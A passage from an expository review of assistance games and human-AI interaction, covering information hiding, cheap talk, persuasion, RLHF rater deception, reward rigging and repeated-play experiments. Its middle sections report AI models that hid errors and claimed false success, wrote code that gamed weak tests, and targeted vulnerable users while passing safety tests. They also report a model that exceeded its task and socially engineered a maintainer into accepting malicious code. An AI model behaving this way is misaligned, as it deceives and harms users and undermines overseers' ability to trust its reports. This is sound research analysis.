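If the human makes mistakes, an assistant can also gain by hiding information when neither player has private information. Suppose the human has to choose between two flags, or settings, for a command. The wrong flag is worth 0. The right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which flag is better. With the summary, she values the better flag at (1 + 7)/2 = 4.

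She is Boltzmann-rational, so if the better flag is worth d more than the other, she picks it with probability e^(βd)/(e^(βd) + 1). With β = 1, the expected payoffs are:

- Manual: ½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.497 + 0.366 ≈ 3.86
- Summary: 4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 4 · 0.982 ≈ 3.93

The summary is better because she picks the wrong flag less often. With the manual, she almost never picks it when 7 is at stake, but she does 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake. With the summary, she picks it less than 2% of the time.

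One might expect the summary to help the most error-prone people, but in this example they do better with the manual. The summary is better only when β is above about 0.77. Its advantage peaks at about 0.09, near β = 1.3, and then shrinks as she stops making mistakes with either. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information doesn't hurt when β is small enough. When β is large enough, it does hurt if it tells her only how much better the best option is. (The second result as printed has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof gives the right direction.)

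This is the weakest of the three reasons. The gain is at most 2% of the payoff, and it comes entirely from the assumption that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length.

Research on AI advice supports the idea that more information can lead to worse decisions, but for other reasons. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses people who get AI advice before deciding how much to investigate for themselves. The advice can make their decisions worse because it changes what they find out. The paper's measure of decision quality leaves out the effort of investigating, which a shared payoff would normally include.

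Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in a fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy was still to show people the AI's full prediction in the cases they decided, and to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident.

### How much should the assistant hide?

An assistant that hides options can convey what it knows about them, but it can also prevent the human from using what she knows about the hidden ones. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products, running 30,000 trials for each setting. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products,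 and the human then chooses from the rest. She is Boltzmann-rational and judges products only by the attribute she can see.

The assistant's best response is to hide the products whose other attribute is lowest, counting any value it can't see as 0.5. This rule gives the following exact averages for a human who chooses at random (β = 0) and one who never errs. The simulation showed the same pattern.

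| Human | Products the assistant knows about | None hidden | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | 4 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Never errs | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Never errs | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Never errs | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products, which amounts to making the choice for her. The more rational she is, the more this wastes what she knows. If she never errs, the assistant should hide no products when it knows nothing about them, one when it knows about two, and two or three when it knows about all five.

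Hiding products is still a poor substitute for telling her the assistant's numbers. If the assistant could tell her all five and she added them to her own, she would average 1.48, up from 1.33. Hiding products achieves a little more than half of that improvement.

### What the results depend on

All three reasons apply only if the assistant shapes what the human sees before she chooses. If she had already seen the full list of CUDA versions, the assistant could still remove the ones that don't work, but she would know which ones it had removed, so removing them would have the same effect as marking them.

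Not all of them require her to know the assistant's policy. The CUDA filter works even if she doesn't know it exists. But if she doesn't know the policy, she may conclude that the missing versions aren't available at all. People often infer too little from missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a laboratory game revealed good information and withheld bad information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what the senders left out.

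How much the human learns depends most on whether the AI shares her payoff. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider a human who wants to guess a string of ones and zeros correctly, while the AI that sees the string wants her to guess as many ones as possible. When the AI signals in its own best interest, she gets at most 1.5 times as many digits right as she would without it. If the digits are independent, she gains nothing. With ten fair coin tosses, for example, she would average five correct guesses with or without this AI, while an AI that shared her aim could tell her all ten.

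### Telling helpful filtering from harmful filtering

One objection is that an outsider can't check whether the payoff is shared. A list that omits versions because they don't work looks the same as one that omits versions because a supplier would rather not support them. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows how far a self-interested sender can exploit this when the receiver can't verify whether any data has been left out. The sender's best strategy is roughly to exaggerate, then report a selection of data that looks as it would if the exaggeration were true.

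Emmons and colleagues accept that real assistants will probably filter for a mixture of good and bad reasons. As a safeguard, assistants could disclose their filtering and let users override it. In the CUDA example, the assistant could display "three incompatible versions hidden" with a button to show them, which would keep the whole benefit of filtering. The assistant would then be communicating through a message instead of through the filter, so it would no longer need to hide anything.

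Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps people draw the right conclusions. In the first version of their study, from 2015, Jin, Luca and Martin found that receivers made better inferences when they knew how often senders of each quality disclosed it. But a harmful assistant could write a false note about filtering. The override is the stronger protection because it lets the user or an auditor install a hidden version and see whether it really fails.

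Disclosure would affect the other two examples differently. If the assistant labels the altered display of machines as hypothetical, it is asking her which type she prefers, which it should have done anyway. In the example with two flags, a human who opens the full manual loses 0.07 on average when β = 1, a small loss in exchange for being able to check the summary.

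## When the assistant can gain by misleading or changing the human

An assistant that hides incompatible software from a list limits what the human sees, but for her own benefit. In an ideal assistance game, it can never gain at her expense. The argument for this has four premises:

- The human and the assistant share a payoff.
- Her goal, θ, doesn't change during play.
- She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action.
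- She knows the assistant's policy.

The last two premises ensure that no policy can make her beliefs wrong on average. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a server is faulty, and P(o) is the probability that she observes o. Then

Σ P(o) · P(faulty | o) = 0.3,

whatever rule the assistant uses to decide what she observes. A reassuring report can lower her estimate only if the absence of one raises it. The assistant can still leave her less certain, but with a shared payoff it has no reason to do so unless this helps her. And because θ is fixed, it can't raise its payoff by changing what she wants. Any policy that is good for the assistant is therefore good for her, judged by the goal she started with.

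The assistant can gain by lying even when it shares the human's payoff. Suppose the human always underestimates the journey to the station by ten minutes. If the assistant tells her that the nine o'clock train leaves at 8:50, she catches it. The lie helps only if she both misjudges the journey and doesn't know the assistant's policy. If she knew the policy, she would add the ten minutes back and miss the train, and if she judged the journey correctly, the lie would only make her wait on the platform.

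### When the payoffs differ

Suppose a human chooses what share y of her budget to spend on cloud computing. The assistant knows the share she should spend, m, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She loses (y − m)². The assistant's developer sells cloud computing, so the assistant loses (y − m − 0.1)² and would like her to spend a tenth of her budget more than she should.

It can't simply report m, because if she believed its reports, it would add 0.1 to each. She would then learn to subtract 0.1, and it would have a reason to add more. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse games of this kind, in which messages are cheap talk, and show that in equilibrium the informed player effectively reports only which of several ranges m lies in. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof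 that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

With two messages, the assistant says "low" if m is below a cut-off c and "high" if it is above. The human responds with the middle of the range, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. When m is exactly c, the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share it prefers, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between her two responses:

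c + 0.1 = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

She therefore spends 15% of her budget after "low" and 65% after "high". Equilibria with more ranges exist only if the bias is smaller:

| How much more the assistant wants her to spend | Largest number of ranges it can report |
|---|---|
| 1% of the budget | 7 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 25% or more | 1, so it tells her nothing |

The assistant doesn't deceive the human, because she correctly takes "high" to mean anything from 0.3 to 1, but she gets less information than the truth would give her. Her average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing and 0 if she hears the truth. The assistant's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could rely on the assistant to be honest. Both would be better off if the assistant could commit to telling the truth.

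The same thing happens when the human has the information. Suppose she knows how urgent her request is, the assistant decides how much computing time to spend on it, and she always wants a tenth more than the assistant thinks is right. She has a reason to exaggerate, so the assistant can distinguish only "urgent" from "not urgent". An assistant that doesn't share her payoff therefore also learns less about what she wants.

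### Who should set the rules of disclosure?

A promise to be honest helps only if the right person decides what the promise covers. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model of persuasion in which the sender commits to what it will reveal before learning the facts. In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses how to investigate and must then report the result honestly.

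His best investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. After that result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough to convict.

| What the judge learns | Defendants she convicts | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The result of the prosecutor's chosen investigation | 60% | 70% |
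| Everything | 30% | 100% |

If the prosecutor could say anything after seeing the evidence, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and acquit. Commitment makes him believable, but only he benefits. The judge knows how the investigation works, hears only honest reports and reasons correctly, yet she makes as many mistakes as she would with no investigation.

The developer of an assistant is in the prosecutor's position if it decides which tests to publish or which warnings users see. Making the developer follow a published rule honestly isn't enough if the developer wrote the rule. The person who relies on the information, or someone who shares her payoff, should write the rule.

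Some developers might welcome a rule requiring full disclosure. The cloud-computing seller would, because honesty cuts its average loss from 0.041 to 0.01. The prosecutor would oppose such a rule because it would halve his convictions.

A weaker rule would let the developer withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as a separate branch of theory from cheap talk, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. Such a rule protects people who treat silence as bad news, but the laboratory receivers that Jin and colleagues studied often weren't suspicious enough of silence. Listing what a developer must disclose is therefore safer than only banning false statements.

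### When the human judges only what she sees

Training can unintentionally make the assistant's payoffs differ from the human's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the people who rate the assistant may see only part of its work.

Lang and colleagues compare a policy's true average payoff, J, with how good it looks to the people rating it, J_obs. The gap between them is

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

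where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the result and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Suppose training finds the policy that looks best, and this isn't one of the truly best policies. It looks at least as good as a truly best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger. Either E⁺ has gone up, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has gone down, which they call overjustification. In the second case, the assistant gives up some real value to make a good impression. Their comparison is a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting explaining last week's work in detail, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

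Both problems can arise in one of their examples. An assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which brings the total to 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because the human dislikes not being told about it. When the log mentions only the drivers, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has hidden a failure. She therefore rates this log at ½ · 1 + ½ · (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives a failure she can see.

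If the installation works half the time, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide errors | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stop after the drivers | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, unless the human thinks a short log conceals a failure more than five times in six. But that much suspicion can lead the assistant to attempt an installation that isn't worthwhile, just to show that it has nothing to hide. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time, so that trying openly is worth −1 on average and the assistant should stop after the drivers. If she is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, she rates stopping at −4.4, so the assistant attempts the installation anyway. With these numbers, no fixed level of suspicion makes stopping look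 best.

The missing premise is that she knows the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an ideal reasoner who knows it. If she knew that the assistant hid every failure, she would rate the short log at −5, and hiding errors would look worse to her than showing them. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and suggest that the training method should instead account for what raters can see. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it three times, though once by luck.

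### What training on approval has done

Two 2024 studies found that language models learned to exploit this gap. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. After the training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was hardly any more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points, and the share of wrong programs by about 18.

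The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. In the programming task, the training reward stood in for human judgement and checked only the two easiest tests, so some of this is to be expected. But the researchers had chosen that reward because human checkers also relied on a few simple tests, and it matched their judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other.

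In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, it played a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise those users and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else normal advice.

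An evaluator who talks to the model as an ordinary user would therefore miss the problem. Adding safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering the training data with another language model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. However, the simulation probably made vulnerable users too easy to spot, because the researchers generated background descriptions implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

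The models in both studies had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results are evidence about what this kind of training rewards, but not about how often current assistants mislead people. For newer models, the hint experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that users often can't learn an assistant's policy by reading its explanations.

Models can also try to influence people whose approval they were never trained to win. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an incident from the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model's task depended on the maintainer's decision, which is enough to create a motive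 for manipulation when the model and the human have different payoffs.

### Choosing which goal to learn

An assistance game treats θ as a fact that the assistant discovers. If a designer instead tells the assistant to pursue whatever goal somebody states, the assistant may be able to influence what that person says.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is worth 10 for a banker and 1 for a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with.

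A learner that can rig the learning process may accept a sure loss to do so. Suppose asking the mother reduces the payoff by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives only 1. Yet a child already committed to banking would get 10 by asking the father and 9 by asking the mother, and one committed to medicine would get 1 by asking the father and 0 by asking the mother.

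Keeping the expected goal fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets its reward for losing. Each goal, "white wins" or "black wins", still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable. But the program makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. To rule this out, the process has to be uninfluenceable, meaning the goal depends only on facts the learner can't affect. Bayesian learning about a fixed θ meets this condition.

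The learner can also refuse to learn. In one simulation, a learner gave two careers, banker and doctor, equal weight until it asked a parent. Both parents would have said "doctor", but it never asked. It went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was really worth −0.1. A second learner took its goal to be whatever the mother would say if asked, so it had no reason to avoid the question, and it earned 0.9.

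That second design works for other learning processes too. For example, a designer could tell the assistant to follow the instructions that people would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the assistant on. The assistant could still tamper with the real envelope, but it would learn nothing by doing so. But people have to settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to give up some protection against manipulation if they want to be able to correct mistakes later.

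### When the human's goal changes

Sometimes what the human wants actually changes, and the assistant can be the cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed θ with a θₜ that can change at every step, partly in response to the assistant's actions.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Each step of this is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and 100 to Bob once he believes. If each step is valued by what he wants at the time, three steps are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the assistant gains by converting him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. The assistant has no false belief about his payoff, and the later Bob really is satisfied.

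The difficulty is deciding which Bob's judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| What the assistant maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| Bob's satisfaction at each moment | It pays to convert him early |
| Bob's judgement at the end | His original objections count for nothing |
| Bob's judgement at the start | It keeps him as he was, even if he would have had good reasons to change |
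| The judgement Bob would have developed without the assistant | It won't help him improve on that, and it can still influence him in unwanted ways |
| Bob's satisfaction at each moment, provided that his preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | The assistant can often do almost nothing |
| Bob's satisfaction in the current step only | It favours clickbait, which pleases him now and disappoints him later |
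| The judgement of one chosen version of Bob | Somebody has to choose the version |
| An outcome that every possible Bob likes at least as much as having no assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They compare training recommender systems on clicks to maximising satisfaction at each moment. Standard RLHF is closer to using Bob's judgement at the end, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

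The last rule in the table, under which the assistant does nothing unless every version of Bob would approve, is the most cautious. It is easier to justify for a news feed, which may become dull, than for a tutor or therapist, which would be useless because its purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule is right for every case, but they are hopeful that assistants can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help one another without having solved the problem.

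### When is a default manipulation?

An assistant that acts first often influences the human without saying anything, for example by preselecting an option. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasons by deceiving them. A preselected option fits neither description well, because it may offer no reasons and deceive nobody.

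Suppose an assistant fills in an order for software that people can pay for monthly or annually. Of 100 people, 70 prefer to pay monthly and 30 annually, but half of each group keeps whatever the assistant preselects. Preselecting monthly payment leaves 15 people with a plan they don't want, while preselecting annual payment leaves 35. Both defaults affect which plan people get because some people don't bother to change them, so we can't tell which default is manipulative from the mechanism alone.

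Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. Here it could leave both boxes empty, although everyone would then have to choose. Other cases have no neutral option. Search results, for example, have to come in some order, and the first result is likely to get more attention.

A more useful test is whether the default would keep its effect if the human knew why the assistant had chosen it. Someone who learns that monthly payment was preselected because most people prefer it has a reason to leave the box ticked, but they have a reason to look again if they learn that annual payment was preselected because it earns the seller more. By this test, the lie about the train is also manipulation, even though the assistant meant well.

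Knowing the assistant's policy doesn't protect the human once the assistant has changed what she wants. Bob, once converted, might learn exactly how the assistant converted him and be grateful. The human has to be able to object to such influence beforehand, so the assistant should ask first. Someone who signs up for a French course has agreed to become a person who enjoys French novels, but Bob never agreed to anything similar.

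### How susceptible are people?

In the theory, a human who reasons correctly and knows the assistant's policy is hard to exploit. Experiments in 2026 tested how far real people can be influenced, and the results depended heavily on the setting.

In direct conversation, AI is now more persuasive than skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems beat professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

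The AIs' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A listener who receives claims faster than she can check them can't reason as the theory assumes, even if the AI isn't deceiving her.

People also resist less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade an AI. So telling people they are talking to an AI, a common proposal for protecting them, may lower their guard. The questions were trivial, though,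 and people may defend political or moral views harder.

Covert influence was much weaker in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

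This doesn't clearly show that hiding the policy gave the chatbot no advantage, because the two treatments also differed in how much argument people received. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could spend the whole conversation on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exposure to arguments than about concealment. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through a debate.

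Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar view after looking for signs of large-scale AI persuasion outside of research studies and finding none. This is reassuring about mass opinion, but less so about an assistant that already has someone's attention and needs only that person's approval, like the model that tried to win over a software maintainer.

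## Repeated play: how learning speed decides who leads

When two players interact repeatedly, one can end up leading without announcing a policy. A player who changes its policy slowly is in effect committed to it, because the other player has time to learn the policy and respond.

In the earlier game with top and bottom, the row player gets 2 if both players choose at once and 3 if it commits to bottom. If it keeps playing bottom, the column player learns that right is now the better reply, and the row player then gets 3 in every round. A row player that adapted quickly would notice that top now earns 4 and switch. The column player would soon go back to left, and the row player would get 2 again.

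### A machine that adapts at seven speeds

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this with people they recruited online. Each participant moved a cursor to choose a number h, while a machine chose a number m that the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The costs were:

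- Participant: ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- Machine: ½m² + h² − hm

The two costs differ, so this isn't an assistance game. For any given h, the machine's cost is lowest when m = h. In the first experiment, the machine moved m part of the way towards h at every update:

new m = m − α(m − h).

Twenty people each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adaptation rates α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the participant immediately.

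The rate changes what the bar shows. If m stays at −0.2, the bar shows ½h² + 0.2h + 0.164, which is lowest at h = −0.2. This is the Nash equilibrium, because −0.2 is also the machine's best reply. If m always equals h, the bar shows 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, and she can reach it by keeping the bar small, without knowing that she is leading.

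Much as the formulas predict, people's typical choices moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg one as the machine learned faster. At the slowest rate, their choices differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash one, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. With 20 people, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of an exact match, but the direction of the shift is clear.

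Being slow isn't enough to gain from leading, though. At a learning rate of 0 the machine was fully committed, but its cost was still the Nash cost of 0.020 because it had stopped at the Nash action. If it had stopped at −0.08, the participant's best choice would have been −0.16, and the machine's cost would have been 0.016.

The slower player also has to take the other's response into account. Chasnov and colleagues note that if people had followed the slope of their own cost while treating m as fixed, changing the machine's speed wouldn't have changed where play could settle. People did better than that because they could try a move and see how the bar changed after the machine responded.

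### What people see of their own costs

In a follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed how much participants could see. People moved a cursor in two dimensions against an AI with five adaptation rates. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another group of 30 saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, shaded to show the cost of nearby positions. In both games, the human's Nash position was (−0.25, −0.25) and the human's Stackelberg position was (0.25, 0.25).

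With the circle, people ended up near the Nash position when the AI's learning rate was 0.001, near the centre when it was 0.01 and near the Stackelberg position when it was 0.1. Their costs fell as the AI learned faster. With the grid, their choices shifted in the same direction but stayed closer to Nash, and their costs rose at the middle rate.

The likely reason is that the grid shows the cost of each nearby position assuming the AI stays where it is. This is nearly true of a slow AI, so the grid is a good guide. A faster AI moves as soon as the human does, so the position that looked best turns out not to be. Following the grid therefore leads to the Nash equilibrium. Part of the effect could also come from the display format, since one display used size and the other used shade.

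### Steering people by changing the rule

In their other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine follow a rule such as m = Lh, which it kept for a whole 20-second trial and revised between trials. Each experiment had 20 new participants and ten revisions. These are the predicted outcomes, with costs calculated from the two formulas:

| Outcome | h and m | Participant's cost | Machine's cost |
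|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leads | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly predicts how the other responds | 0.28 and 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's favourite outcome | 0 and 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the machine added a small constant to its rule in every other trial and measured how the participant reacted. It then chose the best L given that reaction, but this helped the participants and hurt the machine. Play moved from the second row of the table towards the third, although the shift was statistically significant only for the machine's rule, not for the actions.

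In the third experiment, the machine adjusted L without modeling the participant. It tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own cost under each, and moved L toward the value with the lower cost. Play moved from the second row to the fourth, and the machine's final cost wasn't significantly above its minimum of zero.

The theory predicts that L ends up at 5/11. If the participant raises h slightly above 0, her cost rises by 2/15 per unit directly and falls by 22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15 per unit through the machine's reply. The two effects cancel, so she has no reason to leave 0. She responds optimally to what she sees, and the machine gets its best possible outcome. She does better than at the Nash equilibrium but worse than when she was leading.

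Within each trial, the participant moved first and the machine replied at once. The machine still led, because it fixed the rule and she adapted to it. The procedure is close to an A/B test, in which a company shows users two versions of a product and keeps whichever scores better on the company's own measure. It requires no theory of what users want, and it steers them toward whatever scores well on that measure.

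### Learning a shared code

If both players had the same smooth cost with a single lowest point, the machine's speed wouldn't affect where play settles. Once the machine has chosen its best reply, a small change in m barely changes the shared cost, so a human who takes the reply into account stops at the same place as one who ignores it. Speed matters in an assistance game mainly because there can be several good ways to coordinate, and the players have to settle on one.

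Take the earlier game with coloured buttons and objects, with a reward of 1 for success. If the human uses matching colours and the assistant assumes swapped ones, they fail, and each can respond by keeping or reversing its colour code:

| | Assistant keeps its code | Assistant reverses its code |
|---|---|---|
| Human keeps her code | They fail every time | They succeed from the next round on |
| Human reverses her code | They succeed from the next round on | They fail again, and go on failing if both keep reversing |

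Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build their algorithms for the repeated game on the principle that one player must keep its policy fixed while the other adapts. They have the human keep hers fixed. She sees her goal in every round, so she can calculate afterwards what any pair of policies would have earned. The assistant sees only her action and the reward for its own response, so it can't calculate what a different response would have earned.

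They measure success by assistance regret. After T rounds with goals θ₁ to θ_T and rewards between 0 and 1, it is

α · max over fixed pairs of Σ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴬ; θₜ).

The first sum is the total reward the best single pair of policies would have received over the whole game, and the second is the total the players received with the policies they used in each round. The factor α is the share of the best pair's total that the players aim to match. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall from that share per round goes to zero.

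Suppose the assistant in the button game remembers what worked for each button and changes its response to a button after a failure. While the human keeps to one code, the assistant makes at most one mistake per button. If she changes the code S times, the assistant makes at most 2(S + 1) mistakes, however long they play. With α = 1, their regret is also at most 2(S + 1). This bound is not useful if she changes the code every round.

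### Choosing a menu of responses

The human still needs to decide which code to hold on to. In larger games this is a hard computation, and the solution by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues starts by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The menu has one entry for each human action, and the entry says how the assistant will respond. Given a menu, a human with goal θ picks the entry that earns her the most:

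V(menu; θ) = max over entries (aᴴ, aᴬ) on the menu of r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ).

So the two policies don't have to be chosen separately. Once the menu is fixed, her best policy follows from it.

Menus have diminishing returns. Suppose she wants the blue object in six of ten rounds and the red one in the other four. A menu with the single entry "blue button, blue object" earns 6. Adding "red button, red object" earns another 4. Adding "red button, blue object" instead earns nothing more, though it would earn 6 on an empty menu. An entry helps only when it beats everything already on the menu, so lengthening a menu never increases what a new entry would add.

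Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and good approximation methods exist for it. The one in this paper first allows fractional entries, such as half of one response and half of another, and then draws a real menu at random to match. The factor 1 − 1/e comes from the random draw. Suppose k different entries would each satisfy a goal, and the fractional menu includes 1/k of each. The fractional calculation counts the goal as fully satisfied. But if the draws are independent, the real menu contains none of the k entries with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is 25% for k = 2 and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. The real menu therefore keeps at least 63% of the value on average.

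An example shows why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP. A human has k buttons that only send a signal, and an assistant has a library of playlists, each of which suits some of her moods. With k buttons the assistant can use at most k playlists, so the best menu contains the k playlists that together suit the most moods. This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover much more than 63%.

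One could use a learner that guaranteed more than 63% to distinguish them, by giving it random moods for long enough and checking whether any pair of policies it used did better than 63%. The limit applies to the worst case as games get larger. The button game has only four complete menus, so the players can check them all and get everything right.

### Why the human should rarely switch

In the full algorithm, the human runs the menu calculation as if she controlled both players, and then plays her half. The assistant has to find its half by trial and error. Their regret is at most the sum of two losses, apart from a small term for bad luck:

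- the regret of the imaginary planner who controls both players
- the assistant's tracking regret, which is how much less it earns than a player who knew the right menu in every stretch between the human's switches.

Tracking regret grows roughly as √(T × number of switches). The planner can keep its own regret near √T while switching about √T times. The assistant's loss is then about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), which gives the paper's first rate. The assistant can use almost any good tracking method and needs to know only its own actions and rewards.

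The bounds cited in the proof suggest she should switch even less often. With fewer than √T switches, the planner's regret grows to about T divided by the number of switches. At T^(1/3) switches, both losses are about T^(2/3), which is less than T^(3/4) in a long game.

The second rate, √T, requires a code that the players agree on before the game. When the human switches, she plays a secret sequence of actions as an alarm and then spells out the new menu, so the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it. The players choose the alarm at random after the goals are settled, so her ordinary actions have at most a 1/T chance of producing it by accident. No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Making a game 10,000 times longer shrinks the limit on average regret by a factor of about 10 at the first rate and 100 at the second.

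The agreed code wouldn't help in the button game. In a game of a million rounds, the alarm takes 40 presses and the menu takes two more, while relearning the code by trial and error takes at most two mistakes. Signalling is worth it when one action has to serve many goals, because the assistant then learns little from a single reward.

These results have limits:

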